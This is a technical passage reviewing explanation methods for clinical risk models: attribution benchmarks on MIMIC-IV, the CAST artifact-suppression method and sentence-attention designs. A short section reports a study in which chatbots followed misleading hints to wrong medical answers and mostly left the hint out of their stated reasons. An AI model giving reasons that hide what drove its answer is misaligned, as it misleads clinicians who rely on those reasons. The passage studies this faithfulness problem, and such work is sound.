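Gradient-weighted attention works only on networks with attention. Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed it in 2021 because attention weights alone may not explain a prediction. The method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, so a large weight that doesn't affect the output contributes little to the explanation. In its usual form, it sets negative products to zero, averages over the parallel sets of weights in each layer and combines the layers into one number per input. These numbers are never negative, so they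 could not show that the clear chest film counted against edema. They also differ from relevance weights built into a model, which are used directly to compute the prediction.

The other two methods in the comparison are DeepLIFT and GIM. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each part of the network with its activity on a baseline input, and needs only one forward and one backward pass. GIM modifies the gradients in networks with attention, because when one component changes, others can compensate and hide its influence.

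### Scoring an explanation by deletion

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a black box, so Fan and colleagues used a form of the erasure test. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted probability after someone deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks as relevant. A large drop is good. *Sufficiency* is the drop after deleting the inputs that the explanation ranks as irrelevant, so despite its name, a small value is good. They combined the two as

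score = comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose an explanation ranks the low ejection fraction above atrial fibrillation. Deleting the low ejection fraction lowers the invented patient's risk from 45% to 25%, so comprehensiveness is 0.20. Deleting atrial fibrillation instead lowers the risk to 30%, so sufficiency is 0.15 and the score is 0.20 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.17. The opposite ranking would score 0.15 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.12. In this example the right order scores higher, but the size of the credits doesn't affect the score, so an explanation that gave 24 points to the ejection fraction and 1 to atrial fibrillation would also score 0.17.

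### Results on MIMIC-IV

Fan and colleagues trained models on three tasks from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston hospital data. The models predicted death for 137,778 patients, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) for 179,945 samples, and length of stay for 220,853 samples. The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory events with their timing.

For each task they trained three networks: StageNet, which processes events in sequence; a transformer, which relies on attention; and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. AUROCs were between 0.94 and 0.96 for death and between 0.84 and 0.86 for ketoacidosis. For length of stay, StageNet and StageAttn were correct about 58% of the time and the transformer only 24%.

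Pairing each of the three tasks with each of the three models gives nine pairings. Gradient-weighted attention could run on only six, because plain StageNet has no attention layer. Fan and colleagues explained predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and added a baseline that highlighted inputs at random. Each cell below gives the number of pairings in which the method in the row scored higher than the method in the column.

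| | Attention | Integrated gradients | SHAP | GIM | DeepLIFT | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/6 | – | 7/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| SHAP | 1/6 | 2/9 | – | 6/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
| GIM | 0/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | – | 5/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 | – | 5/9 | 6/9 |
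| LIME | 1/6 | 0/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | – | 6/9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random highlighting in three of the nine pairings of task and model, and GIM did worse in two. DeepLIFT's three were all on models with attention. Gradient-weighted attention, integrated gradients and SHAP did better than random highlighting in all nine. Fan and colleagues attribute the one clear failure of gradient-weighted attention to the poorly trained transformer for length of stay. The counts do not show how large each difference was, and the pairings are not independent, since they share three tasks and three models. Even so, the gap between integrated gradients and LIME is hard to attribute to chance.

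The methods also differed in speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset would take about 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. They advise against using LIME and SHAP for deep clinical models, partly because they are slow. Computing time matters to someone auditing a whole hospital population. But SHAP would take only about eight seconds per patient, so for a clinician at the bedside, the stronger argument against these two methods is that better explanations are available.

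Fan and colleagues also suggest adding attention to a model to make it easier to explain. StageAttn predicted about as well as StageNet, although its AUROC was 0.014 lower for death and 0.016 lower for ketoacidosis.

None of these models processed clinical notes. Fan and colleagues caution that the ranking may change with other kinds of data, and mention that GIM has done better on language models. The benchmark is good evidence that explanation methods differ in faithfulness, but it offers little guidance on which one to use on free text.

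### Problems with deletion

Deleting inputs also creates records unlike those the model trained on. Removing a high creatinine value may lower the predicted probability because the value mattered, or because the model treats a missing test as a sign of health, as the additive pneumonia model did with blood urea nitrogen. Deleting words from a clinical note can leave a sentence that no doctor would write.

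A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids this by training a new model on data without the top-ranked inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, reports that many popular methods did no better than random in that test. But the new model may get the same information from inputs that overlap with the removed ones, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the original model ignored the removed inputs.

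An explainable boosting machine shows how much each input really contributes to its predictions, so explanations of it can be checked without any deletion. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained one on a US telephone survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. They then applied Kernel SHAP and LIME to it as if it were a black box, and compared each method's overall ranking of the inputs with the true ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

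For SHAP, τ rose from 0.72 with 25 explanation samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME leveled off at about 0.63, and about six of its ten strongest inputs were among the true ten (an overlap score of 0.45). The comparison covers importance across the whole survey, so it does not give the error for any one person. It agrees with the MIMIC-IV results in ranking SHAP above LIME, and it does not depend on a deletion score.

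### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, which makes their individual weaknesses matter more. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance, and 21 said they had often seen such disagreement. Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods on four datasets.

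The methods disagreed severely on text. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, the researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten was in the same position on both lists. Matching positions is a strict standard, and methods of the same family agreed more on which words belonged in the list. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed when they ranked whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When integrated gradients and another gradient method ranked single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. None of the datasets was clinical, but the text result is a reason for caution when highlighting individual words in hospital notes.

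Two different attributions can both be correct, because they may measure different things. For the invented patient, deleting the low ejection fraction lowers the risk by 20 points, while its Shapley credit is 15. A clinician who sees only "ejection fraction: 15" cannot tell whether 15 is the effect of deleting the value or its Shapley credit. The data scientists also struggled with this. When Krishna and colleagues showed a second group conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they did not know.

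*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates this problem from another, in which one method gives different explanations for different models that make the same predictions. Something close to the second problem appeared when Stenwig and colleagues compared several models that predicted death in intensive care. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, the SHAP rankings often differed between models and from established medical knowledge. SHAP may still have described the models correctly, since they may have learned different patterns from the same patients, some of them as misleading as the asthma pattern.

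### The dispute over post-hoc explanation in medicine

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a widely discussed 2021 objection by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that explanations can help people study a model's general behavior but cannot support a decision about one patient. According to this summary, users often cannot tell whether an individual explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition. *AI-driven analysis by identifying risk factors of VL relapse* also summarizes the objection, adding that people may wrongly assume the model reasons as they do. Ghassemi and colleagues still consider explanations valuable for troubleshooting and audits.

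Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. If a method highlights the area around a kidney, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same pixels. But the inputs in a health record, such as body mass index or glucose, have clear meanings. A clinician who learns that glucose drove a prediction can ask whether that makes sense for this patient, and can distrust the prediction if the model treated a worrying result as harmless. Clinicians who report such cases can also help developers find a fault that affects many patients.

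Clinical notes fall between these two cases. "The ejection fraction is low" has a plain meaning for a cardiologist, but a highlight on that sentence doesn't show whether the model responded to the finding or to wording typical of one ward's template. The reply also depends on the explanation being faithful. If LIME attributes a prediction to glucose when the model relied on something else, the clinician will check the wrong thing. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can be unreliable and recommend a simple, readable model whenever possible.

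*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) traces a more general argument made by critics to Rudin. If an explanation were completely faithful to the original model, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. This argument is persuasive against a simple summary of a whole black box, but less so against a statement about one prediction. A statement such as "without the sentence about the ejection fraction, the model would give 25%" can be exactly true without reproducing the model.

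Hatherley and colleagues defend even inexact explanations. They argue that human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and that other people rely on those reasons anyway. An approximate explanation can also help a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs. Studies of whether such explanations improve clinicians' decisions have found both benefits and harms.

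The comparison with human experts is only partly convincing. A clinician can question a colleague who gives a poor reason, but an attribution is a fixed list of numbers. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite a study in which post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. They also accept that even a perfect explanation does not justify a prediction. For example, an explanation could correctly report that the pneumonia model lowered a patient's predicted risk because of asthma, but this would not be a reason to send the patient home.

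Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, accept post-hoc explanations conditionally. Developers should repeat the SHAP analysis on, for example, 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and reconsider the model if the leading inputs change rank or direction. They should also compare the black box with an inherently interpretable model and check whether the leading inputs are medically plausible. The asthma pattern would probably have passed the resampling test, but the plausibility check could have caught it if asthma ranked high enough to be checked.

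## A language model that predicts death from discharge notes

The networks in the MIMIC-IV comparison received diagnosis codes and laboratory events, which at least have names. Design A takes the notes themselves. Developers usually start from an existing language model. It splits a note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Each layer of the network updates these vectors using the surrounding tokens. The model then combines them into one vector h for the whole note, and a final layer converts h into a risk:

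log-odds = w · h + b

This is logistic regression on the numbers in h, where w holds their coefficients and b is a constant. Developers fit w and b to notes with known outcomes, and usually adjust the earlier layers at the same time, which is called fine-tuning.

The numbers in h have no medical names. If the 212th is 0.8 and its coefficient is 0.3, it adds 0.24 to the log-odds, but a cardiologist learns nothing from that. If the invented patient's log-odds come to −0.5, the clinician sees a 38% risk of pulmonary edema but cannot tell whether the clear chest film lowered it.

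### Asking a general model for the risk

A hospital can also skip the training and ask a general-purpose model. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* describes a prompt that gave GPT-4o a note from the patient's first day in hospital and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether the patient was at risk of dying there. Other prompts ask for the risk as a percentage.

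Such percentages can rank patients poorly. *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 49,832 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. Asking Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for a probability gave an AUROC of 0.66. Asking it for a yes-or-no answer ten times and counting the votes gave 0.75. A convolutional network, which has a much simpler design, reached 0.858 after being trained from scratch on the same notes.

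Larger general models have also performed worse than smaller ones fine-tuned for the task. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Lang1, a one-billion-parameter model trained partly on notes from NYU Langone Health in New York. After fine-tuning, Lang1 had a mean AUROC of 0.852 on five tasks, against 0.725 for DeepSeek R1, which is 671 times larger but was not trained on those tasks. The gap was much smaller for death in hospital, where Lang1 scored 0.959 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.942. Jiang and colleagues suspect that signs of approaching death in notes resemble those in published case reports, which general models have already been trained on.

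On structured records, *ClinicRealm* found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 generally did worse than models trained on the full dataset, as earlier GPT models had in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. Newer general models may have narrowed the gap. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* found that predictions of death in intensive care after a brain hemorrhage varied substantially between prompts. A hospital that rewrites its prompt therefore needs to test the model with the new prompt as it would test a new risk model.

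### Testing the number from outside

Anyone with a set of predictions and outcomes can check calibration, compare subgroups, and repeat the test on later years or at another hospital, all without examining the model's internals. Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 on notes from 2024, after its training data ended, and found it well calibrated on all five tasks. Its readmission predictions were better than chance in every age, sex, race, ethnicity and borough group they examined, with moderate differences between groups. On readmission data from Boston (MIMIC-III), a version fine-tuned in New York had an AUROC only 0.012 below that of a version fine-tuned on the Boston data.

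These tests can show that a model fails, but usually not why. Suppose the invented patient's model relies on the cardiac unit's note template. If the unit still uses the template next year, the model will pass that year's test. At a hospital without the template, its AUROC may fall, but nobody could tell from the lower figure that the template was responsible.

### How shortcuts enter through the notes

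Templates, section headings, rows of separators and automatically imported tables vary with the ward, type of patient and software, so a model can learn to use any of them as a shortcut during fine-tuning. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) warns that associations learned from templates and imported data fail to carry over to other institutions and periods.

Notes can leak the outcome to the model. *ClinStructor* (2025) gives the example of a mortality model trained on notes that record the patient's death. Removing notes written after the outcome prevents the most obvious cases, but in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), Cho, Sutari and colleagues found that this was not enough. They trained a clinical language model to predict which spine surgery patients would go home the day after surgery. Of the 1,956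 hospital stays in their data, 438 ended that day, and for those patients they kept only notes from the day of surgery. SHAP still showed the model relying on words such as "discharge" and "dc", because surgeons had already written down their discharge plans.

Cho and colleagues masked the most influential of these words in the training notes and retrained the model. Calibration improved and the model made fewer overconfident predictions of discharge, but it also missed more patients who did go home, and its AUROC did not consistently improve. They acknowledge that some of the masked words reflected legitimate planning and that the model may infer a masked word from its context. Whether the model should rely on such words depends on who uses it. A bed manager may want a model that collects surgeons' plans, but a surgeon learns nothing from a prediction based on their own plan.

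### CAST: finding and removing artifacts inside the network

Masking works only on words that someone has listed. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) instead look for shortcuts in the network's internal activity. Their method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), predicts 30-day death from the same 49,832 notes that Yoon and colleagues used. The notes come from 39,705 patients, and about 1,830 notes (3.7%) preceded a death. The dataset leaves out patients who died in hospital or went into hospice care, so it lacks many of the deaths that would be easiest to predict.

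Mu and Chen started from two language models trained on clinical text: ClinicalBERT, which processes up to 512 tokens at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which processes up to 4,096. They split longer notes into overlapping chunks, and the network learns to combine the chunks into one vector.

The individual numbers in a token's vector rarely have a meaning of their own, because each takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few items from a long list:

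h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + z₈₁₉₂d₈₁₉₂

Here h is the vector of one token and c is a constant. Each d is a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as h, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. These directions are the internal features. In the main version, no more than 64 of the 8,192 strengths can differ from zero for any token. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible under this limit, which encourages each feature to respond to one recognizable pattern, such as palliative care or a line break. Mu and Chen trained the autoencoders on 200,000 MIMIC notes without using the outcomes, then kept them fixed. The rest of the method has four steps:

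1. For each feature, they collected the ten passages in which it was most active and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model. It wrote a description, chose a category and judged whether the feature was related to death within 30 days. It could attach diagnosis codes only from the results of a search in the official list.
2. They repeated this three times. A feature counted as an artifact only if all three runs classified it as formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to mortality. About half of the features that at least one run had flagged met this standard.
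3. They subtracted the artifacts from each token's vector: h′ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ, where the sum covers only the artifact features.
4. They fine-tuned the later layers and the final layer on the altered vectors.

The subtracted features responded to line breaks, list separators, tick boxes and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC. In a test on ClinicalBERT, blocking these artifact features improved predictions, while blocking the same number of features labeled as mortality-related made them worse. The benefit depends on which features Mu and Chen remove.

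### A signed contribution for each feature

After training, CAST gives every feature a score for each note:

Aⱼ = Σₜ zₜⱼ (gₜ · dⱼ)

The sum runs over the tokens t in the note, and gₜ is the gradient of the log-odds of death with respect to the token's vector. The product gₜ · dⱼ is therefore the effect of adding a little more of feature j at that token. A feature with a positive score raised the predicted risk, and one with a negative score lowered it.

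Suppose a model of this kind predicted edema for the invented patient, and one feature responded to weak pumping. If the feature's strength at the word "low" is 2 and the gradient is 0.3 log-odds per unit, the feature's score is +0.6. Removing the feature and running the network again might lower the log-odds by only 0.5, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and the network may respond differently to large ones.

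Mu and Chen compared the scores with exact removal on 30 notes, using about 180 features in each. The average rank correlation was 0.976, so the scores put the features in almost the right order. The sizes of the scores were less accurate, with an average error of 38% relative to the true effects. A clinician could trust the order of the list much more than the difference between +0.6 and +0.4.

The scores also need not add up to the predicted log-odds, unlike the terms of the additive pneumonia model. The list is therefore a post-hoc explanation, even though subtracting artifacts changes how the model computes its prediction.

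### How well CAST predicts

The table gives the AUROC on 7,568 test notes for autoencoders placed at two layers. "Text deleted" means Mu and Chen removed visible artifacts from the notes before ordinary fine-tuning. "Features only" is a linear model that uses only the internal features. TopK is the autoencoder described above, and Matryoshka is a variant that arranges features from broad to detailed.

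| Language model and layer | Fine-tuning | Text deleted | Features only (TopK) | CAST (TopK) | CAST (Matryoshka) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.778 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.874 | 0.864 |

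The TopK version beat ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four settings, by 0.007 to 0.026, and was slightly worse in the fourth. Deleting the text did almost as well as CAST for ClinicalBERT at layer 11 but made Clinical-Longformer worse. Mu and Chen ran each model with a single random seed, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. Yoon and colleagues' simple convolutional network reached 0.858 on the same task, and only one model in the table clearly beats that score.

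The features-only model is the closest to an inherently interpretable one, since its log-odds are an exact sum over features. Its AUROC was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning in every row, by up to 0.08. Part of that gap may come from leaving the language model itself unadjusted.

CAST's probabilities are badly calibrated. The best CAST model had a Brier score of 0.051. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival, so lower is better. Predicting the overall death rate of 3.6% for every patient would score about 0.035. In the versions shown above, predicted and observed risks differed by 13 to 35 percentage points on average. The likely cause is that training counted each death about 26 times as heavily as each survival, which pushes all the probabilities up. CAST was better calibrated than ordinary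 fine-tuning in most settings, but its output still needs correcting before it can be read as a patient's risk. Mu and Chen describe CAST as a research framework, not a model for clinical use.

They also applied the trained models to 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III. The TopK version again had a higher AUROC than fine-tuning in three settings and a lower AUROC in one. These notes are older and use different templates, but they come from the same hospital, and the autoencoders had been trained partly on MIMIC-III notes. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform at a hospital with its own forms, where removing shortcuts should matter most.

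### What CAST leaves hidden

A language model guessed the names of the features, and clinicians did not check them. The three labeling runs agreed well, but the same model could have repeated the same mistake in each run. Some labels look doubtful. Mu and Chen label one feature that raises the predicted risk as an exacerbation of chronic lung disease in one table and as worsening symptoms in another. Its sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which looks more like standard advice on when to call a doctor. Another feature, labeled as a record of major surgery, responds to the heading "major surgical or invasive procedure". If it responds to the heading and not to the text that follows, it is the kind of artifact that CAST should remove.

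Even a correct label may not explain much. Of the features Mu and Chen list, the one that raises the predicted risk of death most on average responds to a "soft" abdomen, a normal examination finding. The feature may stand for a style of documentation or a group of patients, or it may raise the risk in some notes and lower it in others, which the average would not show. The features that lower the risk most respond to patients walking independently, which makes medical sense.

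In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) match internal features to the diagnosis codes that professional coders assigned to 8,617 MIMIC-IV notes, rather than to labels written by a language model. In eleven open models, they found single features that could identify notes from a given branch of medicine, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in one family of models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the other. However, they used only 17 broad categories, and both of the invented patient's heart findings would fall into the same one, diseases of the circulatory system.

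Another gap arises because the autoencoder's sum never reproduces the vector exactly, which is why its equation has an ≈ sign. CAST passes the remainder to the later layers unchanged. Mu and Chen did this to keep medical information that the autoencoder had missed. But the remainder can also carry shortcuts, and it isn't split into labelled features or included in the list of contributions. The later layers may also reconstruct a subtracted artifact from other features that tend to occur with it.

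### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can also write its reasons in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a list of internal features. Yoon and colleagues built CLSGen to give both a trained risk estimate and a written reason. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only to predict death, it lost the ability to write, and after the eleventh pass through the data it produced meaningless word fragments. CLSGen therefore trains a final layer that gives the risk together with the usual text output, which gives a reason and a yes-or-no answer. Its AUROC was 0.859, about the same as the convolutional network's.

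The written reason supported the written answer in over 99.8% of cases, as rated by another language model. This does not show that the reason is faithful, because CLSGen computes the risk from the vector at the end of the prompt, before it generates the reason, so the reason cannot have produced the risk. The explanations it was trained on came from a second language model, which generated up to five for each note. Yoon and colleagues kept the first one that reached the known outcome, regardless of what led CLSGen to its own prediction. The written answer and the computed risk also did not always match. With the risk cut at 50%, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

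Even if a model writes its reasons before its answer, it can leave out something that influenced the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) added hints to medical questions. When the hint pointed to a wrong answer, ChatGPT followed it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. An earlier doctor's mistaken diagnosis in a patient's notes could mislead a model in the same way, without the clinician learning of it from the model's reasons.

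The reasons a model gives can also include findings that had no effect on its answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 medical exam questions to six models and asked each for the concepts behind its answer. They then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. In one case, GPT-4o-mini cited a newborn's facial abnormalities and heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed its answer.

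That figure probably exaggerates the problem. If a case contains several clues to the same diagnosis, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used them all. This could explain why the share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%), since easy cases tend to have many clues. A yes-or-no answer also hides partial effects. In the earlier example with two heart findings, deleting fast atrial fibrillation lowered the invented patient's predicted risk from 45% to 30%. A model that answers "yes" only above 50% would answer "no" both times, and the test would count the finding as unused. For a risk model, measuring the change in probability is better.

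Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether a written reason helps someone predict what the model will do next. They took pairs of similar cases, such as two people with heart symptoms who differ only in age. One language model answered the first case and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. The measure is

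gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it has removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs from health, business and ethics, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. A model's own explanations helped more than those that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Written reasons therefore carry some information about how a model reaches its answers, and a hospital that wants them should get them from the model that makes the prediction.

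In the same experiment, 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer about the second case. The rate was about 6% to 8% for the larger commercial models. The health questions were short profiles with a yes-or-no answer, so the rates could be quite different for risks computed from thousands of words of notes.

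## Models that weight sentences by relevance

A language model can cite findings that had no effect on its prediction. Design B avoids invented evidence by showing sentences copied from the notes, each with the relevance weight the model used to compute the risk. This makes the design look inherently interpretable, but the weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the risk.

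The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model converts each sentence, or each longer chunk of text, into a vector h_k.
2. A small network gives each vector a score s_k, which can be any number.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1: a_k = e^(s_k) / Σ e^(s_j), where the sum runs over all the sentences.
4. The model averages the vectors using these weights and computes the risk from the average.

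With the simplest final layer, the result is

log-odds = w · (a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + ... + aₙhₙ) + b

Researchers call these weights attention, like the weights inside a language model. Here, each sentence has a single weight, and the notes affect the prediction only through the weighted average. Training requires only each patient's outcome, so nobody has to mark the sentences that matter. Researchers call this multiple instance learning because one label covers a group of items. Pathology uses the same method to classify a slide from thousands of small image tiles.

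### The top-weighted sentence can lower the risk

Suppose the invented patient's three sentences score 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The value w · h_k is what sentence k would add to the log-odds if it had all the weight.

| Sentence | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Risk without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lungs are clear | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 90% |
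| Low ejection fraction | 0.3 | 4 | +1.2 | 12% |
| Fast atrial fibrillation | 0.2 | 3 | +0.6 | 24% |

The products add up to 0.8. If b is the base rate's log-odds of −1.386, the total is −0.586, which is a risk of 36%. A display of the weights would put the clear film at the top. A clinician who saw a risk above the unit's usual 20% might conclude that the film had raised it, when the film had lowered it.

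The fourth column corrects this mistake. Because the final layer is linear, w · Σ a_k h_k equals Σ a_k (w · h_k), so each product a_k (w · h_k) is the exact signed contribution of the vector h_k. Computing these products takes almost no extra work.

A contribution is still not the effect of deleting a sentence. The film contributes −1.0, but deleting it raises the log-odds by 2.8, because softmax then raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. In general, deleting sentence k changes the log-odds by

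a_k (S − v_k) / (1 − a_k)

where v_k is the value of the sentence and S is the weighted average of all the values, here 0.8. Deleting a sentence therefore raises the risk whenever its value is below the average, even if its contribution is positive.

Averaging also combines evidence in ways that a doctor would not expect. A record with only the low ejection fraction would give a predicted risk of 93%. Adding fast atrial fibrillation, a second risk factor, would lower it to 90%, because the new sentence pulls the average down. If a doctor copied the sentence about clear lungs into another note and it received the same vector and score, the two copies would together receive two thirds of the weight, and the predicted risk would fall from 36% to 18% without any new evidence.

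### Finding sentences for a radiologist

*Query-Focused EHR Summarization to Aid Imaging Diagnosis* (McInerney, Dabiri and colleagues, 2020) used design B four years before McInerney's paper on the four designs. Its system is meant to help radiologists, who typically have less than ten minutes for a case and spend most of that time on the images. The radiologist names a possible diagnosis, such as a brain tumor, and the system ranks the sentences in the patient's earlier notes by their relevance to it.

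A sentence's score is h_k · e_q, where e_q is a vector for the diagnosis. In the best version, the language model computes e_q from a written description of the diagnosis and its broader categories. The same sentence therefore gets different weights for different diagnoses.

McInerney and colleagues used later diagnosis codes as the training signal because paying doctors to mark the relevant sentences for every diagnosis would have cost too much. They looked for a diagnosis that appeared in a patient's codes at least twice, then found a radiology report from the year before its first appearance. The model received only the notes from before that report and predicted whether the diagnosis would follow. If a patient with new headaches later received a code for a brain tumor, giving more weight to the sentence about headaches would improve the prediction.

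The main data came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and covered 19,841 patients with notes, a brain MRI and at least one emergency visit. The team limited training to 10,000 examples because computer memory was limited. They also trained a second set of models on MIMIC-III.

In the first of two evaluations of the rankings, radiologists marked about 2% of the sentences in a sample of records as relevant. The best model ranked these sentences above the others with an AUROC of 0.842 (calculated over sentences, not patients), compared with 0.578 for a method that scores sentences by the words they share with the description of the diagnosis.

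Radiologists rated the top 20 sentences from each method for a new set of records, without knowing which method had chosen them. They judged 18.6% of the model's sentences relevant and 17.3% of the word-matching method's, or fewer than four in 20 for both. The model's large advantage in AUROC almost disappeared in these top 20 sentences, which are the ones a busy radiologist would read.

Word matching does well when the notes already name the diagnosis, whether as established or as one of several possibilities. It gave a score above zero to only 361 of the 1,840 sentences that radiologists had marked, so the trained model should be more useful for evidence that does not name the disease. But the ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and they do not show that the trained model helps with such cases in practice.

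### When the contributions stop being exact

The radiology model passes the average through a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, not a linear final layer, so its output cannot be split exactly into contributions. If one unit of such a layer received the invented patient's three products, their sum would be −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which is positive and would pass through unchanged. Separately, the products would give 0, 1.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.8. The film sentence (−1.0) lowers the combined output but produces nothing on its own, so its share depends on which other sentences are present. A rule such as the Shapley value could divide the 0.8, but the result would be a post-hoc explanation.

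Even with a linear layer, a_k (w · h_k) is the contribution of a sentence's vector, which may contain information from other sentences. If a language model processes the whole note at once, the vector for "the lungs are clear" can also carry information about atrial fibrillation from the next sentence. The contribution would still be exact, but the highlighted sentence would not fully account for it. McInerney and colleagues prevent this by converting each sentence to a vector separately. The disadvantage is that a sentence such as "this has improved since yesterday" means little by itself.

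### Cerebra and the missing sign

*A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Cerebra, which estimates dementia risk from structured records, images and notes. It joins the notes into one text, computes a vector for each sentence, weights the vectors and uses a nonlinear network for the prediction. Because each vector also reflects the wider document and the network is nonlinear, the weights don't give each sentence's exact contribution to the prediction.

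Cerebra presents the most heavily weighted sentences as evidence. The weights have magnitude but no direction, so it uses a general language model to label each sentence as a positive, neutral or negative risk factor for dementia. These labels describe each sentence's medical meaning, but they do not show how the note model used it.

This could hide the errors that clinicians most need to find. For example, a pneumonia model of this type might give a large weight to a sentence about asthma and lower the predicted risk because of it. A language model with ordinary medical knowledge would label asthma as a risk factor, so the display would look sensible and nobody would discover that the sentence had lowered the predicted risk.

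Cerebra's combined prediction of dementia within three years had an AUROC of 0.801 at NYU Langone, against 0.735 for the best single data source. Six clinicians each judged 40 cases, half with Cerebra's dashboard and half without. Their accuracy was 83.3% with the dashboard and 65.8% without it, and they rated its supporting evidence as accurate in 62.5% of responses. But the dashboard also showed the predicted risk, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence. Half of the cases were high-risk, while about 5% of patients in the underlying data developed dementia.

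Deleting text and rerunning the risk model shows whether that text raised or lowered the model's prediction. Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026), in *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, did this with a model that predicts whether doctors suspected HIV infection, using data from 13,642 patients at a hospital in the Madrid region. The model splits each record into up to 64 overlapping chunks and weights them. To measure a word's importance, they multiply its attention within each chunk by the chunk's weight and add up the results. They then mask the word in every chunk and check whether the prediction moves toward or away from suspicion.

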